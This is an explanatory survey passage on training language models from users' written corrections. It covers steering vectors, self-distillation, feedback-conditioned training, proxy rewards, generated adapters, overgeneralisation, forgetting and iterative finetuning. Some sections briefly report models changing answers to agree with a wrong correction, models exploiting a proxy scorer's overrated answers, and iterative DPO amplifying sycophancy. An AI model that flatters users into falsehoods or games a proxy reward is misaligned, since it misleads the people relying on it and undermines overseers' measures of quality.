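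When two vectors of length 1 are added, the sum has a component of *1 + cos θ* along each, where *θ* is the angle between them. Adding "concise" and "expert" would therefore leave each at about 55 percent of its original strength, while adding "casual" and "empathetic" would raise each to 146 percent. Two corrections that each have a sensible strength alone could be too weak or too strong together. Vectors also differ in length, so a long one can dominate the sum, and *ORBIT* found that the dominant vector changes from layer to layer.

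Steering vectors add up even when they are at right angles to each other. The sum of *K* such vectors of equal length is *√K* times as long as any one of them, so nine such corrections at the same layer would push the activations three times as far as one. To keep the total push the same, software would have to cut each correction to a third of its strength, which may be too little to have any effect.

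One way to reduce the problem is to add each vector at the layer and strength where it works best. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that earlier studies of adding vectors disagreed, with some finding interference and others mild success. In its own experiments, this method worked reliably, for example when combining a vector for the output language with one for conciseness. But those experiments combined at most three vectors, and Subbiah and colleagues found that each preference had less effect as they added more vectors.

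The angles between vectors don't predict side effects well either. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between the vectors explained at most 23 percent of these effects, and Raj also found it only a modest predictor. The "no tables" vector could therefore be at right angles to the "show the derivation" vector and still change how the assistant writes derivations. *Forecasting Side Effects* describes a better way to rank the likely side effects before steering, but a user would still need to confirm them by testing. Ten vectors make 45 pairs to test and forty make 780, not counting larger combinations.

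## Can a correction be written into the weights without full retraining?

If each correction has its own steering vector, the physics student has more combinations to test each month. Training could instead put all the corrections into one adapter, which can respond differently to different questions. But training requires examples of what the model should write, and a correction like "no tables" is only a comment on something it has already written.

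### Training on the corrected answer

The simplest solution is to have the model turn the correction into a training example. Suppose a student asks about a pendulum, gets a table and types "no tables". With her message in the context, the model answers again in prose. Her software then trains the model to give that prose answer to the original question, with the table and her message removed from the context. The model can't use the message during this training, so the change has to go into the weights.

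A 2025 workshop paper, *Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language*, tested this recipe with very little data. On factual and stylistic tasks, the recipe could beat both ordinary fine-tuning and leaving the feedback in the context. Early tests also showed problems as feedback accumulated, including the model breaking rules it had already learned.

The recipe requires a model that can revise its answer as instructed, and early small models mostly couldn't. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2022) tested GPT-3 models of several sizes by giving them sentences containing up to ten offensive words and asking them to remove up to three specific words. Only the 175-billion-parameter models succeeded more than a negligible share of the time, so the researchers used only those in their other experiments.

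Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, made the method work with a small model, the 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono. They call it imitation learning from language feedback, and tested it on short Python exercises that come with automatic tests:

1. The model writes programs for each exercise, and the researchers keep exercises where every program fails.
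2. A person picks one faulty program and explains what is wrong and how to fix it.
3. A second copy of the model rewrites the program using that explanation.
4. The tests discard rewrites that still fail.
5. Training teaches the original model to produce the working program from the exercise alone.

In one case, a program added every number in a list instead of every other one. The comment pointed out the error and said to slice the list in steps of two.

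The third step was the hardest. Without special training, only 2.0 percent of CodeGen-Mono's rewrites passed the tests, compared with 0.4 percent when the comment came from a different exercise, so the model used the comments, but only slightly. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the second copy on 44 faulty programs with human comments and human repairs. After that, 19 percent of its rewrites passed, and it repaired 78 of 128 new exercises at least once in 30 tries. They then trained the original model on those 78 repairs.

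| What CodeGen-Mono trained on | Programs that passed, new exercises |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 26% |
| Reference programs supplied with the exercises | 22% |
| Comments and repairs by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model | 19–25% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% |
| The second copy's repairs, based on human comments | 36% |

With 122 human comments in total, the paper's method scored 36 percent, 10 points above the untouched model, which is a lot for so few comments. The headline increase, from 22 to 36 percent, is relative to a model trained on reference programs. The test had only 100 exercises, so the method's 3-point lead over human repairs may not mean much.

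Chen and colleagues suggest that the reference programs did badly because they were less like the code the model already wrote, so learning from them required larger changes to the weights. By that reasoning, it would be better to train the student's assistant on its own revised answers than on text from a physics book. But the experiment relied heavily on tests to remove failed repairs, and no test can check whether an explanation suits the student. The human work was also expensive, since each comment and repair took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

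### Three questions and thousands of generated examples

In *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026), people supply only a written set of rules and three example questions. A model splits the text into separate rules, then writes new questions to which some of them apply. It checks every rule against each question and answers with only the relevant rules in the context. The same model is then trained to answer without any rules, by matching the probabilities it gave to the 100 most likely tokens at each point when the rules were present. These probabilities carry more information than the answer's wording alone.

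In one test, Qwen3-8B priced shopping carts under 30 discount rules. After training on only the three example questions, it answered 3 percent correctly. With 8,000 generated questions, accuracy reached 30 percent when the model was given all 30 rules while writing its training answers, and 36 percent when it was given only the relevant ones. Giving only the relevant rules also made up for less realistic questions. With about 4,000 examples, SIEVE, which filters the rules this way, scored 34 percent, compared with 27 percent for a version that trained on questions from the same program as the test but was given every rule.

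The filtering step could help the student. If her software applied "no tables" when generating explanations but not lab timetables, the training data would include the exception missing from her one-line note. Asawa and colleagues expect the method to work for personal preferences, but they tested only rules and reference documents with checkable answers.

SIEVE failed with Llama 3.1 8B, which priced 4.5 percent of carts correctly with the rules in its prompt and 3.4 percent after training. The method needs little human input but a lot of computing. Asawa and colleagues trained all the weights on eight data-centre graphics cards. They report that LoRA adapters did worse but give no figures.

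### Learning from the user's next message

These recipes need the model to write a better answer before training can begin. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip that step. They go back to the original answer and measure how the user's next message would have changed the chance of each token in it:

1. The model answers a question, and the user replies.
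2. Software prepares a second prompt, which contains the question plus the user's reply as a hint about how to answer.
3. The model reads its original answer after each prompt, and the software records the probability of every token.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the hint raised its probability and less likely if the hint lowered it.

The model reading the second prompt is the self-teacher. It has the same weights as the model in training, and its only advantage is that it has the user's reply in view. If *p* is a token's probability after the original prompt and *q* its probability after the second one, the training signal is:

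*A = log(q / p)*

A token whose probability falls from 0.30 to 0.03 gets log(0.03 / 0.30) = log 0.1, or about −2.3. One whose probability rises tenfold gets about +2.3, and one whose probability doesn't change gets zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The next table uses invented probabilities.

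| Token | *p*, question only | *q*, with the objection | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
| comma | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, where the answer continued instead of stopping. Later tokens are penalised less because, after the comma, a word like "water" is likely with or without the objection. "YES", the correct word, becomes slightly more likely. A single score for the whole answer would have penalised it along with the rest.

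The log ratio follows from the aim of self-distillation, which is to make the model without the message match the model with it. At one point in the answer, let *p(v)* and *q(v)* be the two probabilities of each possible next token *v*. A standard measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they match:

*D = Σ p(v) log[p(v) / q(v)]*

Training treats *q* as fixed and changes the weights that determine *p*. Writing ∇ for the rate of change with respect to those weights, the product rule gives:

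*∇D = Σ ∇p(v) log[p(v) / q(v)] + Σ ∇p(v)*

The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since *∇p(v) = p(v) ∇log p(v)*, and *log[p(v) / q(v)]* is −*A(v)*, what remains is:

*∇D = −Σ p(v) A(v) ∇log p(v)*

To reduce *D*, training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which pushes each token's log probability up or down according to *A(v)*. The software can use only the token the model wrote instead of calculating the whole sum, because that token is a random draw from *p* and gives the right result on average.

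That argument assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues' main experiment used logged chats with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the calculation is only an approximation there.

### What 14,000 conversations changed

The researchers took 14,000 real conversations, with about 50,000 user replies, from a collection that favours chats with complaints or requests for changes. They trained two Qwen models and two versions of Olmo3-7B, one from an early stage of assistant training (SFT) and one from a later stage (DPO). The table shows scores before and after training.

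| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B SFT | Olmo3-7B DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
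| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test. Qwen3-4B had the largest single gain, 8.2 points on general requests, but its score on difficult mathematics and coding fell by 1.2 points from 9.0. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the signal is weaker or less stable in models that interpret follow-up messages less reliably. For the Olmo models, most changes were under a point.

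The largest improvements came on tests in which another language model judges the answers. Gains were between 0.2 and 1.3 points on IFEval, which a program can check and which is closer to the student's corrections. Learning from many users' complaints therefore made these models only slightly better at following instructions.

Two checks help show where the gains came from. Copying GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can't explain them, because training Qwen3-4B to imitate those models' logged answers lowered its score on general requests from 37.9 to 18.9. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random conversations, which contained fewer complaints, it gained 1.4 points on general requests instead of 2.6 and lost 0.6 points on mathematics and coding.

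Irrelevant messages seem to do little harm. If a user asks for an email and then asks for 27 × 4, the second message barely changes the probability of any word in the email, so the training signal is close to zero. By contrast, a request to make the email formal gives words such as "Hey" and "Quick" a strongly negative signal.

Wrong corrections are more dangerous. If the student insists that a heavier pendulum swings faster, and the model changes its answer to agree, self-distillation will train it towards giving that wrong answer even without her message. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles to the second prompt to guide how the model interprets the user's message.

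### Adapting to one user

The same method can train a model on one person's replies. In the first personalisation test, Qwen3-4B summarised online posts for a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly answers. Qwen3-8B played the user, commented briefly on each summary, and judged the results.

After 50 replies, the judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85 percent of the time. After 200, the figure was above 95 percent. The software updated the weights once for every 16 replies, so the first result took only about three updates. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 replies, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

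The student could plausibly send 50 corrections in a month, but hers would be less informative than those of the simulated user, who had one consistent profile and commented on nothing else. The judge had the same profile and an instruction to ignore factual accuracy, so the test can't show whether the shorter summaries left out anything important.

The researchers also gave the original model the user's full profile in its prompt. The trained model matched this version and sometimes did better. So for a preference the student can describe, a good note in the prompt would work about as well from the first day. Training is more useful for preferences that show in her reactions but that she has never put into words.

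### Which weights change?

Kleine Buening and colleagues don't say which weights they trained, but they list no adapter settings, so they probably updated all of them. This still took far less training than full retraining would, since two passes over 50,000 replies in batches of 32 come to about 3,100 small updates. But as with full retraining, the student would need a saved copy of the model to undo the change.

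Kara and Ersoy show that self-distillation also works with an adapter. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with LoRA at rank 64, eight times the rank in the earlier example. Switching the adapter off restored the original model, which served as the teacher, so they didn't need a second copy in memory. They still used four data-centre graphics cards.

### Feedback on the faulty step

Kara and Ersoy's experiment mainly tested what kind of feedback to give the self-teacher. They trained on 282 difficult mathematics problems and compared a complete reference solution with a critique that followed the model's own attempt. A 32-billion-parameter model with access to the reference solution wrote the critique, copying the attempt's correct steps word for word, replacing the first wrong step and continuing from there. A third version used GRPO with right-or-wrong scores.

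| Training signal | Average accuracy over 12 attempts | Majority answer correct | At least one attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (GRPO) | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Critique of each step | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Feedback aligned with the faulty step worked best on all three measures, but the test had only 30 problems. The critique beat the reference solution by four problems in the second column and one in the third. Kara and Ersoy also reported each method's best result at any point in training, chosen separately for each measure on the same 30 problems, which makes all the scores higher than they would be on new problems.

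The token-level signals may explain the difference. A reference solution usually differs from the model's attempt in wording and notation, and may take a different approach. When the self-teacher saw the reference solution, it gave lower probabilities to nearly every token of the attempt, even when the attempt was entirely correct. The aligned critique produced strongly negative signals around the error and positive ones on the steps before it.

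The critique had to copy the correct steps. When it marked a step as correct without repeating it, the model's correct tokens still received negative values. Kara and Ersoy suspect that the self-teacher relies on a known copying mechanism in transformers, which needs the original words in the context.

If the student's assistant drops a square root in the third line of a derivation, training it on its own derivation with that line corrected may therefore work better than training it on a textbook solution. The in-place edits described earlier produce such corrected derivations, and saving them for training might work better than saving comments such as "the third line is wrong", although Kara and Ersoy tested only critiques from a large model.

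### Teaching a model which answers attract which comments

Self-distillation uses feedback such as "too long" as advice to the model. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to treat the feedback as a description of the answer that follows. Each training example contains the feedback, then the question, then the answer that received the feedback. The training data includes both good and bad answers. After training, the prompt begins with the feedback the user would like to be able to give, such as "correct and concise".

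*LeTI* (2023) applied an earlier form of this idea to programming. Each example began with a token marking the solution as right or wrong, then gave the problem, the solution, and any written feedback from the program that had checked the solution.

The ideal result follows Bayes' rule. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and feedback *c*:

*p(y | x, c) ∝ p(y | x) × p(c | x, y)*

The first factor on the right is how likely the original model was to give the answer. The second is how likely that answer is to receive the feedback. Suppose the student's assistant gives a long answer 80 percent of the time and a short one 20 percent, and she responds "clear and brief" to 10 percent of long answers and 60 percent of short ones. Asking for "clear and brief" weights long answers at 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and short ones at 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The chance of a short answer therefore rises from 20 to 60 percent.

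Suppose she responds "too long" to half the long answers and 5 percent of the short ones. The weights are then 0.40 and 0.01, so a prompt that begins with "too long" produces a long answer about 98 percent of the time. Her software would have to train on her complaints but put praise in the prompt afterwards.

Luo and colleagues found that feedback in the prompt changed how a trained Qwen2.5-7B model answered. The model scored 68.5 percent on a set of math problems when the prompt began with praise and 17.1 percent when it began with harsh criticism. Feedback that mentioned unnecessary code raised the share of answers containing code to 74.3 percent.

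After this first stage, they had the model answer new questions with praise in the prompt, collected fresh feedback on those answers, and trained it again. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the feedback and supplied the scores for GRPO.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Correct answers only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback, first stage | 28.8 | 43.5 |
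| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Learning from comments therefore matched learning from scores, which is encouraging for tasks where people find it easier to comment than to give a mark. In a separate comparison, vague comments in the style of ordinary users led to results only 2.5 points lower than professional-style reviews did. The method still relied partly on scores, though, because Luo and colleagues used the correctness of answers to choose their first training examples and GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

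Corrections about length, like the student's first, can cause serious problems for this method. When the praise in the prompt included words such as "concise", answers became shorter during the second stage and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which short answers were praised for brevity, and training on that praise made the next answers even shorter. Once they removed comments about length, answers grew steadily longer. A person would presumably stop typing "shorter" when the answers were short enough, but the training loop had no such limit.

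This method also needs a note, because the weights store what each kind of feedback means, but the prompt still has to name the kind the user wants.

### Turning comments into a reward

Reinforcement learning can require judging tens of thousands of answers, far more than an expert could read. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train a second model, the proxy, to imitate the judgment of an expert who comments on a small share of the answers. The proxy then scores the rest.

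The model in training can find answers that the proxy overrates, so the proxy's scores keep rising while the expert's opinion of the answers falls. Ye and Benton therefore train against the proxy for a while, collect expert comments on the latest answers, update the proxy with them, and repeat.

In the small-model experiment, one copy of Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and another was the proxy. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised story quality by 39 points out of 100 but took on the order of 100,000 judgments. The table shows how much of that improvement was achieved by each of the methods that needed fewer judgments.

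| How the proxy learned from the expert | Share of the improvement | Expert judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Scoring guide in its prompt, revised each round | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on comments and scores, small data set | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on comments and scores, large data set | 100% | 3 times fewer |

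The comments contributed more than the scores. With the same amount of data, leaving out the scores and deliberation made no difference, so an expert may only need to write comments. A proxy that learned only from scores was much less robust, and the stories began to get worse within 200 training steps in every round. Rewriting the prompt with GEPA brought no improvement in this task, although it had worked well for Qwen3-8B on tasks with checkable answers.

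Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and an AI expert is probably more consistent than a person. They also trained all the weights. For the student, the main problem is the number of comments. Even the smallest fine-tuning set-up started with 3,000 comments, which would take her two and a half years at 100 a month, and smaller sets initially made the proxy's judgment worse. The approach is better suited to an organisation that wants to teach a model shared standards than to one person with a laptop.

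### Adapters generated directly from text

All these methods require training each time the model has something new to learn. A trained hypernetwork like HyperSteer's, which produces a steering vector, avoids that, and similar networks can produce a whole LoRA adapter in a single pass.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, build their hypernetwork largely from the language model itself:

1. The model reads a text followed by a set of extra "memory" tokens, with a special adapter attached that helps it store the text's content in those tokens.
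2. Software collects the memory tokens' activations from every layer.
3. A small transformer combines them, passing information between tokens and between layers.
4. Software cuts the resulting numbers into the matrices *A* and *B* of an ordinary LoRA adapter.
5. The original model answers questions with the new adapter attached and the text removed.

The number of memory tokens depends on the adapter's size. The rank-8 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in the earlier example has 65,536 numbers. Each memory token provides 4,096 numbers per layer, so the adapter for that one matrix needs 16 tokens. A layer with several matrices needs correspondingly more.

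Charakorn and colleagues built two earlier systems of this kind. Text-to-LoRA (2025) starts from a description of a task, and Doc-to-LoRA (2026) starts from a document. Liu and colleagues argue that Text-to-LoRA compresses the whole text into a single internal state, and that each layer's adapter in Doc-to-LoRA can draw only on that layer and earlier ones. In SHINE, information can also flow from later layers to earlier ones. Liu and colleagues report that SHINE answers questions about a text better than earlier methods and improves further with more training.

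None of this work tests corrections. SHINE was trained on 6 billion tokens of general text and then on questions about passages, so its adapters mainly store what a passage contains. A correction such as "No tables" has almost no content to store, but its adapter would have to change how the model answers questions on every subject, and nothing in the text indicates where the rule should stop applying. A task description is closer to a correction, but it states what to do from the start, whereas "shorter" makes sense only alongside the answer that prompted it.

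A correction also contradicts the model's default behavior, and Liu and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues (2026) on failures that occur when a generated adapter conflicts with the base model. To handle the student's messages, a hypernetwork would probably need to train on many examples that each include a question, an answer, a complaint and the later answers the user accepted. The chat logs that Kleine Buening and colleagues used contain much of this material. If such training worked, her laptop could turn each complaint into a small adapter within seconds, without doing any training itself.

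## Does a correction stay where it belongs, and does it survive the next one?

An adapter that holds the physics student's corrections is active whenever her assistant answers, whatever the subject. If she says "be brief" about emails, the assistant may also shorten its medical advice. Later training can also undo earlier training, so a correction that worked in March may stop working when she adds another in April.

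### Why one sentence doesn't set its own limits

The student typed "no tables" after an explanation of pendulums. She may have meant no tables in explanations, no tables in physics or no tables at all. All three rules would change the pendulum answer in the same way, so forty more complaints about physics explanations wouldn't show which one she meant. The assistant needs a case where the rules give different results, such as a lab timetable that she was happy to see as a table. But people mostly comment when something is wrong, so the assistant gets no message about the timetable.

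Training also spreads corrections for a mechanical reason. The earlier account of context as a change of weights used the matrix *ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²*, which adds *Wδ* to a layer's output when the input is *a*. For a different input *b*, the same matrix gives:

*ΔW b = Wδ × (a·b) / ‖a‖²*

If *a* and *b* have the same length, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. With *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0.6, 0.8), 60 percent of the change meant for *a* also reaches *b*, while an input at right angles to *a* is unaffected. This is only a sketch, because real training alters many layers at once, but it suggests that a correction spreads most easily to questions the model represents similarly, whether or not the student would group them together.

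An early study, *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022), compared short written rules with fine-tuning on tasks such as classifying restaurant reviews. Fine-tuning needed as many as 100 labelled examples to match the gains from one to seven written rules. It also sometimes introduced new bugs while fixing one, whereas the written rules didn't hurt performance on inputs where they didn't apply.

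### Training on cases where the correction doesn't apply

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, call this spread overgeneralisation. Their method, C3PO, generates the missing counterexamples, so the user supplies only one sentence. One of their examples asks for nothing but a code snippet in answer to specific Python coding questions:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of request where the feedback might apply.
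2. For each category, it writes requests where the feedback does apply, such as one for a basic queue in Python.
3. It also writes near misses, which look similar but should get the usual kind of answer, such as a question about good C++ libraries.
4. Software adds unrelated requests from an existing collection, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
5. The small model answers every request as usual. Where the feedback applies, it also writes a revised answer that follows it.
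6. Training favours the revised answers where the feedback applies and the model's original answers everywhere else.

The training loss has three terms:

*L = L_DPO(applies) + λ₁ L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ L_SFT(near misses)*

The first is the loss from DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For a revised answer *y⁺* and an original answer *y⁻*, it is:

*L_DPO = −log σ( log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )*

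Here *π* is an answer's probability in the model being trained, *π₀* is its probability in the original model, and *σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves the probability of the original answer, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or 0.22. The other two terms rise when the model's old answers become less likely, and *λ₁* and *λ₂* are the weights on those terms.

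Stephan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by GPT-4. GPT-4, or a simple program where that was enough, compared each new answer with the original model's on a scale from −1 to 1. The first column below is the average improvement in following the feedback where it applies. The second is the average size of the change elsewhere, which should be zero. The combined score is the average of the first figure and one minus the second, so a model that ignored all feedback would get 0.5.

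| Method | Follows feedback where it applies | Changes elsewhere | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Feedback in the prompt, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Training on revised answers, plus original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO without counterexamples | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
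| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

C3PO caused about 70 percent less unwanted change than a prompt did, and about a sixth less of the wanted change. Every other method scored much closer to leaving the model unchanged, and DPO without counterexamples scored below that. Stricter protection wasn't better, because a model trained to match the original's full probabilities on irrelevant requests followed the feedback much less well where it did apply.

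GPT-4 both wrote the boundary cases and judged most of the answers, so the test measures scope as GPT-4 understands it. The student might define the scope differently. She could check a dozen of the generated near misses and relabel any she thinks are wrong, which would be easier than writing a precise rule.

The strength of training also affects how much a correction changes other behavior. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models worked out a hidden rule in a game and then trained on it. After training on the rule as a sentence, a model could recite it perfectly but didn't act on it, so the researchers trained on examples of the rule in use. For Qwen3.5-4B, cutting the usual learning rate to a quarter reduced collateral change from 0.14 to 0.01, and the model still scored 0.79 on the rule.

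### Judging where a preference applies

C3PO's base model dates from 2023, and newer small models can often identify where a saved preference applies when that is their only task. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) gave Ministral-3-8B requests along with saved preferences, many of which didn't suit the situation. On one benchmark, when the model only had to label each preference "apply" or "suppress", it caught 84 percent of the unsuitable ones. When it wrote an answer instead, a judge rated the leakage of unsuitable preferences at 9.3 out of 10. When it had to label the preferences and then answer, it caught only 19 percent.

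To find out why, the researchers measured a decision score for each preference, *s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)*. Telling the model that it would have to write a personalised answer raised the average score by 3.0 before it wrote anything. Telling it to write a fixed phrase raised the score by only 0.1. The scores still separated suitable from unsuitable preferences about as well as before, but nearly all of them had moved towards "apply". A preference with a score of −2 has a 12 percent chance of being labelled "apply", and adding 3 to the score raises that to 73 percent.

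This kind of error is fairly easy to correct. When Jang and colleagues subtracted the average shift from each score, the share of unsuitable preferences that the model detected rose from 15 to 71 percent in that test. A simpler remedy, which doesn't need the scores, is to ask the model in a separate call which preferences apply and add its labels to the prompt. This reduced leakage from 9.3 to 2.7, and the answers followed the suitable preferences better. Leakage fell less on two other sets of questions, from 8.1 to 4.5 and from 6.9 to 6.0.

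Larger models have the same weakness. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 identified 99 percent of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them, but its answers scored 9.4 for leakage. *PairPref* (2026), which tests preferences in 1,227 pairs of situations, also found that models often select the appropriate reply but apply the preference in both situations when they write the replies themselves.

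A separate call to judge whether a correction applies suits written notes, because software can drop "no tables" from the prompt before the model writes a timetable. A single adapter trained on many corrections has no list of notes to filter, so it has to learn when each correction applies from its training data, as in C3PO and in SIEVE, which shows the model only the relevant rules. Separate adapters would be more flexible, since software could attach each one only when the model judges that it applies.

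### What the next correction does to earlier ones

The formula for how a change spreads also explains forgetting. Suppose *a* is an input from the student's twelfth correction and *b* is one from her third. If the two point in similar directions, training on the twelfth correction also changes the output for *b* and may undo what the third achieved. The early tests in *Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language* showed this problem, and in 2026 Asawa and colleagues still left interference between updates to future work.

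Forgetting isn't inevitable, though. Kleine Buening and colleagues used self-distillation to teach one Qwen3-8B model three preferences in turn, with 500 user replies for each. The earlier preferences remained strong while the model learned the later ones. But the researchers chose preferences that don't conflict, and Claude Haiku 4.5 both played the users and judged the answers. Teaching the model the student's "shorter" and "show the derivation" would be a harder test, as would teaching it twelve corrections instead of three.

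Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) measured learning and forgetting separately in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*. They defined acquisition as the accuracy a model gains on a new task, and retention as the average change in its scores on five general tests. They ran 1,200 training runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B on five tasks. Two of the tasks contradicted the models' existing habits, for example by using base nine in arithmetic problems without stating the base.

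The choice that affected acquisition most was how far the self-teacher moves during training. After each step, software can shift the teacher's weights *θ\** towards the weights *θ* of the model in training:

*new θ\* = (1 − α)θ\* + αθ*

At *α* = 0 the teacher stays frozen, and at higher values it takes on what the model has learned, including any errors. As *α* increased, acquisition rose and then fell. For Qwen, a moving teacher beat a frozen one at every rate tested up to 0.10, with a median loss in retention of less than half a point. In one comparison on base-nine arithmetic, the best rate raised acquisition by 42 points and lowered retention by 0.6 points. At the fastest rate, 0.25, Qwen ended at or below its untrained accuracy on every task in the main comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning usually reached the highest acquisition, but when it did, retention fell by 3 to 21 points.

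These retention figures suggest that general ability holds up, but they offer little evidence about whether earlier corrections do. Zuin and colleagues started every run from the original model, so there were no earlier corrections to forget. A model corrected for using tables could also start using them again without scoring any lower on a general knowledge test.

Separate adapters may protect earlier corrections better. Stephan and colleagues trained one adapter for each piece of feedback, then tested ten pairs by adding the two adapters together. The combined models followed both pieces of feedback about as well as models with a single adapter, and their behavior changed no more where the feedback did not apply. This is encouraging, but a month of corrections would produce far more than two adapters.

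*Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) tested longer sequences of standard language tasks on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. In all three models, training a single adapter on one task after another caused the most forgetting. Isolating the tasks helped, and keeping the updates at right angles to each other helped more, as the formula predicts. The methods with the least forgetting merged each new update into a single adapter.

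### Thousands of edits to one model

Research on model editing has tested much longer sequences. An edit usually changes one fact, such as the state in which a harbour lies. *HoReN* (2026) gives a formal version of the test. After *N* edits, the model *f* must satisfy two conditions for every edit *t* from 1 to *N*:

- *f(x) = yₜ* when *x* is the edited question or a paraphrase of it
- *f(x) = f₀(x)* when *x* is an unrelated question, where *f₀* is the original model

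Each new edit must therefore work without breaking any earlier one. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy had dropped sharply with every method after 50 edits, and two fine-tuning methods were close to zero after 250. To see whether the models had forgotten the edits or never learned them, the researchers compared the earliest and latest quarters of the sequence in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. With the fine-tuning methods, recent edits scored considerably higher than early ones, which indicates forgetting. With WISE, another method, both quarters scored about equally badly, which rules out forgetting as the explanation. Two methods seemed stable on average only because they left unrelated answers unchanged, while their success on the edits themselves declined.

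Edits made with some newer methods last much longer. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports better retention than earlier methods after 4,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In examples from *HiEdit* (2026), Llama 3 8B still answered correctly on both early and recent edits after 20,000 edits, while other methods often failed, particularly on the early ones.

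*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) traces the success of several such methods to a shared normalisation step. The step brings successive updates closer to right angles with each other, which limits interference, and keeps their size bounded, which limits the model's overall drift. When the researchers removed the step, performance collapsed immediately.

These results don't carry over directly to the student's corrections. A question about one harbour has little in common with most other questions, so an editing method can keep its update narrow. But "no tables" and "shorter" should both affect explanations on any subject, so their inputs overlap almost completely, and no method can make those inputs orthogonal.

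### Repeated rounds of training

If the student's software trains the assistant every week on its own revised answers, each round learns from text shaped by earlier rounds, so a slight preference for short answers could in principle grow each time. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether traits grow this way. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. GPT-4o-mini rated the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted it as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

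When each round trained the original weights to imitate the previous model's text, traits mostly persisted or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. Amplification was also fragile in the chat experiments, where superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 examples but faded almost to nothing by the sixth round in runs that began with 26.

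With DPO, by contrast, traits grew when each round continued from the last round's weights and the training data always preferred the newest model's answers to the original model's. This happened across a wide range of settings, and the traits sometimes became extreme. The text stayed fairly coherent, but in one example the sentences became much shorter. Starting each round from the original weights mostly prevented the growth.

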